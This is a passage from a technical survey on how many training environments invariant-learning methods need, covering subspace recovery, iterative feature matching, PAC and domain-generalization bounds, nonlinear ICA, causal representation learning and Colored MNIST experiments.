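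Two environments are enough for any d_e if their environmental variances differ and the mixture loses no information. The means can take any values, even identical ones. Two environments suffice because the difference between two covariance matrices can reveal all d_e directions at once, while the difference between two means is a single vector and reveals only one. Wang and colleagues point out that two is also the minimum, because a learner with one environment cannot tell invariant features from environmental ones.

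More classes can also lower the count when only averages are available. With k classes, each class has its own average in each environment, so E environments can give up to k(E − 1) differences between averages. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023), which extends the method, proves that about d_e/k + 1 environments are enough. For 100 environmental dimensions and ten classes, that is 11 environments instead of 101. In the two-class Gaussian model, the second class doesn't help because its averages are the first class's with the sign reversed. For regression, the paper gives a count of d_e + 1 environments.

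### Tests of subspace recovery

Wang and colleagues tested both algorithms on the linear problems of Aubin and colleagues, with five invariant and five environmental dimensions and 10,000 observations per environment. On the problem modeled on the cows and camels example, where IRMv1 had done slightly worse than ordinary training, both algorithms matched the error of the best invariant predictor with a few environments. On the problem built like the Gaussian model, ISR-Mean did so once there were more than five environments, as the theorem predicts.

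In that second problem, the variances are the same in every environment, so ISR-Cov has no signal to use. Wang and colleagues therefore made a variant in which the environmental standard deviation varies between 0.1 and 0.3. On this variant, ISR-Cov matched the best predictor from E = 2, while the other methods did about as well as before. This confirms the theorem on data that satisfy its assumption, which the original benchmark does not.

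They also applied the algorithms to features from trained neural networks on three real datasets. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. The researchers treated each type of background as an environment. For a network trained in the ordinary way, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and the environments are images of men and images of women, ISR-Cov raised worst-group accuracy from 46.4% to 79.7%.

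In some cases the gains were smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Average accuracy on CelebA fell from 95.1% to 90.1%, although Wang and colleagues describe it as roughly unchanged. For Waterbirds networks trained to do well on their worst group, ISR-Mean slightly lowered accuracy on that group, from 90.8% to 90.4%. The environment labels came from the background or the person's sex, so someone had already identified the environmental feature. The results show that the algorithms can remove a known shortcut from a network, which is easier than discovering an unknown one.

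### What covariance methods assume

IRM requires the distribution of the label given the features to be the same in every environment, whereas ISR requires this of the distribution of the features given the label. Both conditions hold for z_c in the Gaussian model, but in other data one can hold without the other.

The table shows how ISR-Cov behaves when the second environment changes in different ways. In the first environment every feature has variance 1, and the learner looks for one invariant direction.

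| Second environment | Covariance difference for z_c, z₁, z₂ | What ISR-Cov selects |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ and z₂ have variance 4 | 0, 3, 3 | z_c |
| only z₁ has variance 4 | 0, 3, 0 | any mix of z_c and z₂ |
| only the means change | 0, 0, 0 | any direction |
| z₁ and z₂ have variance 1.5, and z_c goes from mean 1 and variance 1 to mean 2 and variance 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | a mix of z₁ and z₂ |

In the third row the learner can fall back on the averages and ISR-Mean, at the cost of d_e + 1 environments.

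The last row is the most damaging. The best coefficient on z_c is 2 in both environments, so its relation to the label is invariant and IRM would accept it. This happens if z_c causes the label and its distribution shifts. ISR-Cov discards z_c and keeps unstable features. A learner with a lot of data would at least have a warning, because none of the eigenvalues is zero. In the second row, the learner would have no warning unless it already knew that there is only one invariant dimension.

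Variances that differ only slightly between environments are also a practical problem, because noise can make an environmental eigenvalue look like zero. For a single feature, the usual formula for the error of an estimated variance implies that about 15 observations with label +1 in each environment are enough for the gap between variances of 1 and 4 to be twice its standard error. A gap between 1 and 1.1 requires about 1,800. Wang and colleagues reduce the problem by running ISR-Cov on many pairs of environments and averaging the resulting subspaces, so extra environments still help even though two are enough in theory.

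### Iterative feature matching

*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) also compares the distribution of features given the label, but it searches for matching directions instead of subtracting matrices. In its model, the covariance of the environmental features in environment e is any covariance matrix plus a random part G_eG_eᵀ, where G_e is a square matrix of independent standard normal numbers drawn afresh for each environment. The random part prevents two environments from agreeing by coincidence.

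The algorithm, called IFM, needs to know the number of invariant dimensions. It works as follows:

1. Divide the training environments into separate batches.
2. Using the first batch, find the largest set of perpendicular directions along which the covariances given the label agree in every environment of the batch, and project the data onto it.
3. Repeat on the projected data with the next batch, until only as many directions remain as there are invariant dimensions.
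4. Fit a classifier to the projected data.

The invariant directions always agree, so the largest matching set contains all of them. Some environmental directions also survive each round, and we can estimate roughly how many by comparing free parameters with equations. Choosing 32 directions out of 64 environmental ones leaves 32 × 32 = 1,024 free parameters. Each environment after the first imposes 32 × 33/2 = 528 equations, one for each independent entry of a symmetric matrix. Three environments therefore give 1,056 equations, which exceeds the number of free parameters and so typically rules out a match on 32 environmental directions.

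Ruling out a match on a single direction would take far more environments, because each further environment imposes only one equation against 63 free parameters. By this count it takes 65 environments, which is d_e + 1 again. IFM needs fewer because each round roughly halves the number of environmental directions left. At most about 32 remain after the first round, so the second round searches a smaller space. Each round uses a separate batch of environments, so the directions that survived the first have no special tendency to match in the second. With 1,000 environmental dimensions, about ten rounds are enough.

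Chen and colleagues prove that IFM finds the optimal invariant predictor after on the order of log d_e rounds, with a probability that approaches 1 very quickly as d_e grows. They summarise this as order log d_e environments. Their proof also lets the size of each batch grow with log d_e, so the proven bound on the total number of environments is closer to (log d_e)². Both are far below d_e when d_e is large.

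The richer covariances do not help IRM. Chen and colleagues prove that, if E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some score made only of environmental features still satisfies IRM's constraint in every environment. As with the squared-error version of IRM, each environment confines the solutions to an ellipsoid through the origin. With two environmental features and two environments, the ellipsoids are ellipses. Because these are closed curves that cross at the origin, they must cross again somewhere else, and the second crossing gives the score made only of environmental features. The proof extends this argument to any number of dimensions.

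Ordinary training on the pooled data fails too. With at most d_e training environments and suitable parameters, any linear classifier that does well enough in every training environment does no better than guessing once the environmental means are reversed.

In simulations with 3 invariant and 32 environmental dimensions, IFM was the most accurate method when all methods had the same number of environments, from 3 to 15. A second experiment added a row of 28 noisy pixels to images of handwritten digits. The mean of the noise depended on the digit, and its covariance varied across 12 environments. At test time, the noise was unrelated to the digit. With a three-layer network, ordinary training reached 56.0% accuracy and IRM 56.1%. Matching covariances at only the last layer reached 65.2%. Matching them at every layer reached 77.9% when each layer used all environments and 75.5% when each layer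 used a separate batch of environments.

The digit experiment tests a method related to IFM that trains the features and the classifier together. IFM itself matches covariances before training anything to predict the label, which Chen and colleagues say would not yield informative features here. Using a separate batch of environments for each layer did slightly worse than using every environment at every layer, so the separate batches seem to matter more for the proof than for performance. The researchers also chose hyperparameters by accuracy on the test environments, which probably inflates the reported accuracy by an unknown amount.

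Two environments are also enough for the model of Chen and colleagues. Their appendix gives an algorithm that subtracts the two covariance matrices, much as ISR-Cov does, and proves that it works. They call it "extremely brittle" and prefer IFM because feature matching applies to general network architectures. That argument is weaker now that Wang and colleagues have applied subtraction to network features. Both approaches assume that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. If they don't, IFM may project those features away. IFM's proof also requires the environmental covariances to vary.

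### Environments drawn at random

The results so far guarantee success in every possible environment, provided the training environments are varied enough. Parulekar, Shanmugam and Shakkottai (2023), in *PAC Generalization via Invariant Representations*, drop that assumption and prove a weaker guarantee. They consider linear structural causal models with n variables besides the target. Training and new environments both come from interventions drawn at random from the same fixed distribution, and no intervention changes the target's equation.

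A selection of features counts as approximately invariant if the gradient of the squared error, with the classifier on top held fixed, has length at most ε in every training environment. The theorem says that order

(n⁴ + log(1/δ))/δ′

training environments are enough. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of these environments, a selection that is approximately invariant in all of them stays so in a new environment, except with probability at most δ′. Setting aside the logarithm, the count is of order n⁴/δ′.

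The proof treats each selection of features as a yes-or-no rule that classifies environments by whether the selection is approximately invariant in them. By a standard result in learning theory, a rule that gives "yes" on enough random environments is likely to give "yes" on a new one. The number needed is proportional to the VC dimension of the set of rules, which measures how many different patterns of answers they can produce. The squared length of the gradient is a polynomial of degree four in the n feature weights, with about n⁴ terms, so the VC dimension is at most of that order. If the learner sees only a linear mixture of the variables, it has to choose a matrix with about n² entries, and the bound on the number of environments rises to order n⁸/δ′.

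The bounds are smaller if all the interventions act on the same k variables:

- For hard interventions, order k⁴/δ′ environments are enough, whatever n is.
- For soft interventions that change the equations' coefficients, the bound is of order m^(4k)/δ′, where m is the largest number of parents of any of the k variables. This improves on n⁴ only if m^k is less than n.

Ignoring constants, the general formula gives 100,000 environments for n = 10 and δ′ = 0.1, while hard interventions on three variables need 810. Approximate invariance must also hold in finite samples, and for ε = 0.1 and variables bounded by 1, the theorem requires about 3 million observations in each of the 100,000 environments. These figures show how the requirement grows, and real problems probably need far fewer. In the paper's experiment, with seven variables and interventions on three of them, 3 to 20 training environments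 were enough for most approximately invariant selections to carry over to most new environments.

The guarantee covers typical environments, but invariance can fail badly in rare ones. Parulekar and colleagues illustrate this with a chain X₁ → X₂ → … → Xₙ → Y in which X₁ is always 1. Each environment independently breaks each link between the X variables with probability 1/2 by setting the later variable to 0. Every other variable copies its parent unless its link is broken. If any link is broken, Y is 0, so X₁ alone looks like an invariant feature with coefficient 0. If every link holds, Y is 1 and the coefficient is 1. With n = 21, this happens in about one in a million environments. A guarantee for most environments can exclude this case, which avoids the roughly 2ⁿ training environments needed to cover every one.

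The example also shows that this kind of guarantee does not identify causes, since the learner may accept X₁ indefinitely even though the direct cause of Y is Xₙ. If the method's assumption fails, the whole guarantee is lost. When Parulekar and colleagues tested on a different kind of intervention, which randomly flipped the signs of the coefficients, fewer selections carried over.

### Recent bounds without a causal model

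Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume no structural causal model. A domain, their word for an environment, can be any distribution over inputs and yes-or-no labels. They assume only that some classifier in the class being considered has an error below τ − α in every domain, for example below 25% when τ is 30% and α is 5%. The learner must return a classifier with an error of at most τ in all but a small share of new domains, drawn from the same distribution as the training domains. It does this by minimising the classifier's worst error over the training domains.

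The number of domains needed depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of splitting the set in two, some classifier has an error below τ − α on every domain in one part and above τ on every domain in the other. If all the domains are very similar, the dimension is 1. Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the number of domains needed in terms of this dimension, and the bounds match up to logarithmic factors.

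The domain shattering dimension is at most of order d log(1/α), where d is the VC dimension of the classifiers. For linear classifiers, d is the number of input dimensions plus one, so the number of domains guaranteed to suffice is again roughly linear in the dimension. A small α raises it only slightly. The returned classifier may still rely on environmental features if they work tolerably well in nearly all domains, so this result concerns prediction only.

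Such guarantees require the domains to be drawn at random. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves lower bounds on the total number of training samples when an adversary chooses the domains. These bounds hold even when a single classifier is correct on all the training domains and the new one.

Sample size also matters when domains are drawn at random. In a preprint, *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) derives a requirement for the number of observations per domain. One part of it shrinks in proportion to 1/E and the other does not depend on E, so adding domains lowers the requirement only to a fixed floor. Fan and colleagues' error formula for EILLS has the same form. Zheng's requirement comes from an upper bound on the error, so meeting it guarantees success, but Zheng does not prove that a learner with fewer observations per domain must fail.

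## Nonlinear features: when no number of environments is enough, and what restores identification

The thresholds for invariant risk minimization (IRM) rely on a linear mixture, but pixels are a nonlinear function of the objects in a scene. For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can satisfy IRM's penalty almost perfectly in any finite set of training environments and still use the environmental features nearly everywhere else.

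### A predictor that is invariant only near the training data

The idea works even with one environmental feature z_e of variance 1. Suppose its mean for examples with label +1 is 2 in the first environment and 3 in the second, and its means for label −1 are −2 and −3. A representation can output only the invariant feature z_c when z_e lies between −8 and 8, and both features otherwise. About one training example in seven million falls outside that range, so on the training data a classifier using this representation is practically identical to the invariant predictor. In a new environment where examples with label +1 have mean −20, every example falls outside the range. The classifier then uses z_e, whose correlation with the label is now reversed, and gets almost every example wrong.

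The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues does the same in many dimensions. It uses the Gaussian model behind the linear threshold, but the input can now be any function of the features that loses no information. Suppose every environmental variance is 1. The construction puts a ball of radius √(ε·d_e), for any ε above 1, around each training mean μ_e and around its mirror image −μ_e, where the examples with label −1 are centered. The representation outputs only z_c inside the balls, and both z_c and z_e outside them. The classifier on top is the one that ordinary training on the pooled data would choose.

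A Gaussian example in d_e dimensions almost always lies about √d_e from its mean, so slightly larger balls contain nearly all the training data. The share outside them is at most

p = exp(−d_e · min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8).

With d_e = 1,000 and ε = 1.5, a typical example lies 31.6 from its mean, the balls have radius 38.7, and p is about 3 in 10¹⁴. A learner would need about 37 trillion examples to expect one that reveals the difference. The bound is weak in low dimensions. With d_e = 10 and the same ε, p is 0.73.

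The IRM penalty is a squared gradient, so it shrinks with p². If the means have squared length 1,000, the bound in the proof puts it below 10⁻²³. The predictor's gain from using z_e on the rare outside examples shrinks only in proportion to p. For any fixed λ, the gain can therefore outweigh the penalty once d_e is large enough, and this predictor then does better on the training objective than the invariant one. Penalising differences in error rate between environments doesn't help either, because the variance of those error rates is at most p²/4.

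Now take a new environment whose mean is at least (√ε + δ)√d_e from every training mean and every mirror image. The predictor uses the environmental features there on all but a share

q = (2E/(√π·δ)) · exp(−δ²)

of the examples. With E = 10 and δ = 3, that share is about 0.05%. (Two steps in the printed proof of this bound are wrong, but the bound holds whenever d_e is at least 2.)

The required distance is 134 in this example, or 4.2 standard deviations in every feature, but the failure also occurs in much less unusual environments. By direct calculation, a distance of about 30, or less than one standard deviation per feature, is enough to put almost all of the new environment's examples outside the balls. This is because the examples scatter around their own mean in 1,000 dimensions, and nearly all of this scatter takes them further from the training means.

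If the new environment also reverses the relation between the environmental features and the label strongly enough, the predictor's error exceeds 97.5% minus q. Flipping the mean of one training environment is not enough, because the new examples then fall inside that environment's mirror ball, where the predictor does not use z_e. The new mean has to be a reversed combination of the training means and far from each of their mirror images.

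### Do the training environments have to cover the space?

Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM fails unless the training environments approximately "cover" the space of possible environments. Suppose the possible environmental means fill a ball in d_e dimensions, and each training environment protects against new means within half the ball's radius of its own mean or that mean's mirror image. Each of these two regions has 1/2^(d_e) of the ball's volume, so covering the ball takes at least 2^(d_e − 1) environments. That is 512 for d_e = 10 and about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ for d_e = 1,000. If the possible means are unbounded, no finite number is enough.

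Rosenfeld and colleagues add that once the environments cover the space, ordinary training would perform as well as IRM. The theorem doesn't establish this, and a small example contradicts it. Suppose the mean of z_e for label +1 can only be +3 or −3, and the training data contain nine environments with +3 and one with −3. There is also one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1. Ordinary training on the pooled data uses z_e, and its error is 1.8% in the nine environments and 54% in the tenth. The invariant predictor's error is 15.9% in all ten. So invariance can greatly reduce the worst-case error even when the training set includes every possible environment. Training for the worst environment, which Rosenfeld and colleagues also mention, would not have this problem.

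More basically, the theorem proves that a bad predictor exists but doesn't show that training would find it. A network would have to learn to switch z_e on at a boundary where it has no data, and it is not obvious why gradient descent would produce such a switch. Even in the linear experiment of Rosenfeld and colleagues, training sometimes failed to find a bad solution that had a lower objective.

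But the lack of data outside the balls also means that training doesn't push the network to ignore z_e there. The network's behaviour there depends on the architecture and the optimiser, which the theory leaves out. Beyond the objective and the number of environments, any guarantee for nonlinear IRM needs assumptions about the mixing function or the hidden variables, which several lines of work supply.

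### Recovering hidden variables from environment labels

In independent component analysis (ICA), an observation x is a function f of independent hidden sources, which the learner has to recover. If f is linear and the sources are not Gaussian, one environment is enough.

If f is nonlinear, one environment is not enough to identify the sources without further structure. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2018) cites a 1999 result that for any two variables x₁ and x₂ there is a function of both that is independent of x₁. Any observed variable could therefore be mistaken for a source. The percentile argument that fits a causal model to two variables in either direction gives such a function.

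Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016), in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*, get around this by cutting a time series into segments, which serve as environments. They assume that the source distributions change from segment to segment while f stays the same. A network is then trained to predict which segment each data point came from. With unlimited data, the best classifier computes, for each segment, the log-density of x in that segment minus its log-density in the first segment. The subtraction cancels the volume factor of f, as in the proofs about causal graphs, and leaves a function of the sources alone.

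Suppose two Gaussian sources, s₁ and s₂, have variance 1 in the base environment. Environment A raises the variance of s₁ to 4, and environment B does the same to s₂.

- A minus base gives 0.375s₁² − 0.69.
- B minus base gives 0.375s₂² − 0.69.
- A single environment that raised both variances would give 0.375(s₁² + s₂²) − 1.39.

With A and B, the learner can determine s₁² and s₂² separately. With only the combined environment, it can determine how far the point (s₁, s₂) is from the origin, but not in which direction.

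Each environment beyond the first contributes one weighted sum of the n unknown functions, with one function for each source. Separating the functions requires n independent sums, so the theorem of Hyvärinen and Morioka needs at least n + 1 segments. In general, the network's outputs are a linear mixture of these functions, which linear ICA then separates. For Gaussian sources with changing variances, the signs can also be recovered because f is invertible.

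The number of environments rises when more can change about each source. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) lets each source's distribution depend on k quantities that the environment sets. For a Gaussian source with a changing mean and variance, k = 2. With n sources there are nk unknown functions, and nk + 1 environments are enough if the changes are independent enough, which means 21 environments for ten such Gaussian sources. The theorem also allows noise in the observations and fewer sources than observed dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues cover distributions outside this family with 2n + 1 environments. Their proof compares the first and second derivatives of each source's log-density, so there are two unknowns per source. They consider every assumption in their theorem weak or natural except the requirement that environments vary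 this much.

All these counts are sufficient, but the theorems do not show that they are necessary. The counts grow with n because the learner has to recover every source at every point. *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* points out that recovering a causal graph over observed variables is easier, because it only requires finding which entries of one matrix are zero at one point.

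The kind of change also matters. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that if the sources are Gaussian and only their means change across environments, no number of environments separates them. For example, if two independent sources have variance 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives another independent pair with variance 1 but different means, which fits every environment equally well. The learner still recovers the sources up to a linear mixture, which reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one.

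The theory requires every hidden variable to change between environments, but in the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, an invariant feature keeps the same distribution given the label. The condition therefore fails for the features that IRM is meant to find. Hyvärinen and Morioka show that if some sources never change, their method still recovers the ones that do. A learner could use this to identify which features to avoid, but not to isolate the invariant ones.

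#### Tests and the role of unlimited data

Khemakhem and colleagues built an estimation method, iVAE, from a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data into hidden variables and reconstruct it. On simulated data with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 observations, the average correlation between recovered and true sources was above 95%, while three autoencoders without segment labels failed. The theorem requires at most 11 segments here, so this experiment does not test the minimum. A smaller demonstration, with two sources whose mean and variance changed, used the required five segments and recovered the sources up to a rotation and a sign flip.

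According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), the guarantee for iVAE requires an infinitely flexible generative model, an approximate posterior over the hidden variables that can match the true one, infinite data, and an optimiser that finds the global maximum. With infinite data, the learner knows the distribution even in the region that holds 3 in 10¹⁴ of the examples, which is why the positive theorems and the failure theorem are compatible. With a realistic dataset, a learned network can still behave arbitrarily in regions far from the training environments, even when the sources are identifiable everywhere in theory.

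### A nonlinear version of invariant risk minimization

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, combine iVAE with a search for causes. Their method, iCaRL, has three steps:

1. Recover the hidden variables, using the label and the environment together as the signal that changes.
2. Pick out the direct causes of the label among them.
3. Train a classifier on those causes alone.

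They drop the assumption that the hidden variables are independent given the label and environment, since two causes of the same label generally become dependent once the label is known. The joint distribution must still have an exponential form, with k statistics across all the hidden variables and at least two per variable. The theorem requires k + 1 distinct combinations of label and environment, which is at least 2n + 1 for n hidden variables. With ten hidden variables, that means at least 21 combinations, so a yes/no label requires at least 11 environments and a ten-class label at least three. Allowing more complicated dependence adds statistics and so increases the number of combinations required.

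Lu and colleagues note that their method needs no environments at all if the label takes enough distinct values. This is possible because the second step looks for pairs of hidden variables that become more dependent when we condition on the label, which doesn't require invariance. Lu and colleagues claim that only pairs of direct causes do this, but a pair can also include an indirect cause. If X₁ → X₂ → Y ← X₃, for example, conditioning on Y also links X₁ to X₃. Including X₁ does little harm to prediction, because the resulting set is still invariant.

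Their main synthetic test uses the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, where X₁ has variance 1 and Y equals X₁ exactly. The noise in X₂ has standard deviation 0.2 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 100 in the test environment. A random neural network turns the two hidden variables into ten observed ones.

| Method | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.06 | 220.79 |
| IRM | 0.08 | 149.60 |
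| iCaRL | 0.29 | 28.16 |
| iCaRL with an ordinary autoencoder in step 1 | 0.26 | 1,174.96 |

The errors are mean squared errors. iCaRL beats the alternatives by a wide margin, a gain Lu and colleagues call very clear, and the last row suggests that the identification step matters. But Y has variance 1, so always predicting zero would give a test error of about 1, far below iCaRL's 28. When the mixing was linear, iCaRL's test error was 1.01, no better than predicting zero, while ordinary training and IRM reached 0.00. The test environment is extreme, with noise fifty times larger than any in training, and the theorem's guarantee covers it only with unlimited data. The setup also violates the theorem's assumptions, because X₁ has no spread once Y is known.

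### Hidden variables that cause one another

Causal representation learning tries to recover hidden variables and the causal graph that connects them. Most of its results on how many environments are needed concern *perfect* interventions, which replace one hidden variable's equation with a fresh random draw that doesn't depend on the variable's parents. The learner usually doesn't know which variable an environment changed.

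Recovering independent sources is not enough to identify causal structure. Suppose z₁ and z₂ are independent hidden variables with variance 1. An alternative model with hidden variables z₁ and w = z₁ + z₂, and an arrow from z₁ to w, produces the same observations if the mixing function is changed to match. Both models also fit environments that raise the variance of z₁ or of the second variable's noise. A perfect intervention on z₂, which replaces it with a fresh draw independent of z₁, does distinguish them. After the intervention, w still depends on z₁, so w cannot be the variable that was replaced.

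Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, proved that for linear causal models with linear mixing in general, an observational environment and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable are enough for identification. If even one hidden variable lacks an intervention, more than one model fits the data. When each interventional environment targets one variable, n + 1 environments are therefore sufficient and necessary for n hidden variables.

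Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) showed in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* that n + 1 environments are still enough under arbitrary nonlinear mixing if the hidden causal model is linear and Gaussian. Without a restriction on either the mixing or the hidden variables, the number is unbounded.

Without either restriction, the known guarantees use two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable. Suppose two environments both cut z off from its parents and make it normal with variance 1, with mean 0 in one and mean 1 in the other. Every other equation is the same in both, so the difference between the log-densities of the observations is z − ½, which gives z. Comparing one perfect intervention with the observational environment is less informative, because the difference then also depends on the parents of z.

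Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that such pairs are enough for any number of hidden variables. For two hidden variables, they showed that one perfect intervention on each, plus an observational environment, is enough if the distributions are not finely tuned to one another. Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues (2025) reach similar counts in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, using differences in the first derivatives of the log-density. One perfect intervention per variable is enough when the mixing is linear, even if the hidden causal model is nonlinear. With general mixing, they use two per variable and don't need to know which environments target the same variable.

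| Result | Hidden variables | Mixing | E that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyvärinen and Morioka | n independent sources, one changing quantity each | invertible, nonlinear | n + 1 |
| Khemakhem and colleagues | n independent sources, k changing quantities each | no information lost, noise allowed | nk + 1 |
| Hyvärinen and colleagues | n independent sources, more general distributions | invertible, nonlinear | 2n + 1 |
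| Lu and colleagues | n variables, dependence allowed | no information lost, noise allowed | at least 2n + 1 label–environment combinations |
| Squires and colleagues | n variables, linear causal model | linear | n + 1 (also necessary) |
| Buchholz and colleagues | n variables, linear Gaussian causal model | nonlinear | n + 1 |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | n variables, general causal model | invertible, nonlinear | 2n |
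| Varıcı and colleagues | n variables, general causal model | invertible, nonlinear | 2n + 1 |

The first four rows require changes that are varied enough across all the sources, and the last four require perfect interventions on single variables. Silencing one gene at a time comes close to perfect interventions. Comparing photographs from different countries does not, because the weather, buildings and cameras all change together and still depend on their usual causes.

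## Experiments with neural networks: Colored MNIST, DomainBed and CoinRun

The theorems on nonlinear features do not establish what a trained network does with a finite dataset and a few environments. The best-known experiment is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues designed in 2019 to test IRM on images.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues processed each greyscale image of a digit from MNIST in three steps:

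1. Give it a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
3. Colour the image red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with some probability. That probability is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment.

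The digit therefore predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. The colour does so 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
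| Best possible rule that ignores colour | 75% | 75% |

The network trained in the ordinary way relied on colour and did far worse than guessing when the relationship between colour and label reversed. It had presumably memorised some of the flipped labels too, since no rule based on digit and colour can average more than 85% in the two training environments.

IRM's result is impressive for E = 2, although its accuracy is six points below the greyscale network's, a gap that Arjovsky and colleagues call slight. IRM also had some help from the test environment, since its hyperparameters were chosen for the best worst-case accuracy over all three environments, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*

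### Why two environments were enough

Despite their pessimistic theorem, Arjovsky and colleagues suspected that two environments suffice when only the right representation can give the same average label in both. Colored MNIST is simple enough to check this by hand, because all that matters about an image is whether its digit is high (5 to 9) and whether it is red. The table gives the probability that the label is 1.

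| Image | Colour wrong 10% of the time | Colour wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| high digit, red | 0.964 | 0.923 |
| high digit, green | 0.250 | 0.429 |
| low digit, red | 0.750 | 0.571 |
| low digit, green | 0.036 | 0.077 |

A representation groups these four kinds of image, and it is invariant if each group has the same probability of label 1 in both environments. That probability changes for all four kinds, so any grouping that leaves one kind on its own fails, and only four groupings remain. Grouping by colour fails because red images have label 1 with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. Putting all the images together is invariant, and so is grouping by whether digit and colour agree, but both give every group a probability of 0.5, which is useless for prediction. The last grouping, by digit, is invariant and predictive, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25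 in both environments.

Kamath and colleagues prove that, for the whole family of such environments, any two different colour rates would have given the same answer and a third would not change it. The environmental feature here has dimension d_e = 1, so E = 2 also agrees with the d_e + 1 count for linear models.

### When the penalty accepts the wrong rule

This argument applies to IRM's full constraint, which allows any classifier, whereas IRMv1 only checks whether rescaling the predictions would help. Kamath and colleagues show that a predictor can pass IRMv1's check but violate the full constraint, even with enough environments.

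In their failing case, the digit is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, and the colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. The labels are −1 and +1, and the loss is half the squared error. Consider rules that reverse their prediction when digit and colour both reverse. Two numbers describe such a rule: a, its prediction when digit and colour both point to +1, and b, its prediction when the digit points to +1 and the colour to −1. If the colour is wrong with probability β, the IRMv1 penalty is zero when

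(0.9 − 0.8β)a² + (0.1 + 0.8β)b² = (0.9 − β)a + (β − 0.1)b.

Each side of the equation is linear in β, so a rule that satisfies it for two values of β satisfies it for all of them. Subtracting one environment's equation from the other's leaves either a = b or a + b = 1.25. If a = b, the solutions are the rule that always predicts 0 and the digit rule, which has a = b = 0.8. If a + b = 1.25, there are two more solutions, (0.956, 0.294) and (0.294, 0.956), and both use colour.

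| Rule | a | b | Loss, β = 0.2 | Loss, β = 0.25 | Loss, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.938 | 0.446 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Digit only (full IRM) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the linear penalty | 0.956 | 0.294 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The colour-using rule has a lower training loss than the digit rule, so IRM with the linear penalty selects it and does worse than ordinary training when the colours reverse. Adding environments does not help as long as β stays below 0.28 in all of them. Raising λ, the weight on the penalty, makes the result worse by moving the solution from that of ordinary training towards this colour-using rule. The full IRM constraint selects the digit rule with the same two environments, so the data are sufficient and the failure comes from the linear-penalty objective.

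In this case, the damage affects only the confidence of the predictions. All three non-trivial rules follow the digit whenever digit and colour indicate different labels, so they classify 90% of images correctly in every environment, including the reversed one.

With squared error, the same algebra gives the two extra rules only when α(1 − α) is at most 1/8, where α is the probability that the digit is wrong. This means α must be below about 0.146. Colored MNIST, the original benchmark, uses 0.25, so the linear penalty is harmless there and the benchmark did not expose the problem. Kamath and colleagues found a similar failure with the logistic loss when the digit is wrong 5% of the time.

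They also trained neural networks on coloured digits, 100 times per method with random hyperparameters. On the original problem, IRMv1 clearly beat ordinary training on test loss, but choosing among those networks by their training objective would have picked one that did worse on the test than always predicting 0. On the failing case, the two methods did about equally badly, although the exact calculation predicts that IRMv1 does worse, perhaps because the networks didn't reach the exact optimum. IRMv1's disadvantage became clearer with an architecture that processed the digit and the colour separately.

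### When two environments stand for a whole family

Colored MNIST works partly because its environments belong to a simple family, indexed by one number. Kamath and colleagues ask when training environments from such a family reveal what is invariant across all of it. They give two contrasting results:

- Suppose the probabilities change continuously with the index θ, which runs from 0 to 1. Even training on every environment with θ below 1/4, an uncountable number of them, may not be enough, because the distributions can start to change in a new way beyond that point.
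- Suppose the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, so that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere, and the number of possible inputs is finite. Then almost any two environments are enough for the full IRM constraint. For the linear penalty, the general proof needs a continuum of training environments, such as an interval.

So the number of training environments needed can be two or a continuum, depending on how smoothly the world varies, and a learner cannot determine that smoothness from its training environments alone.

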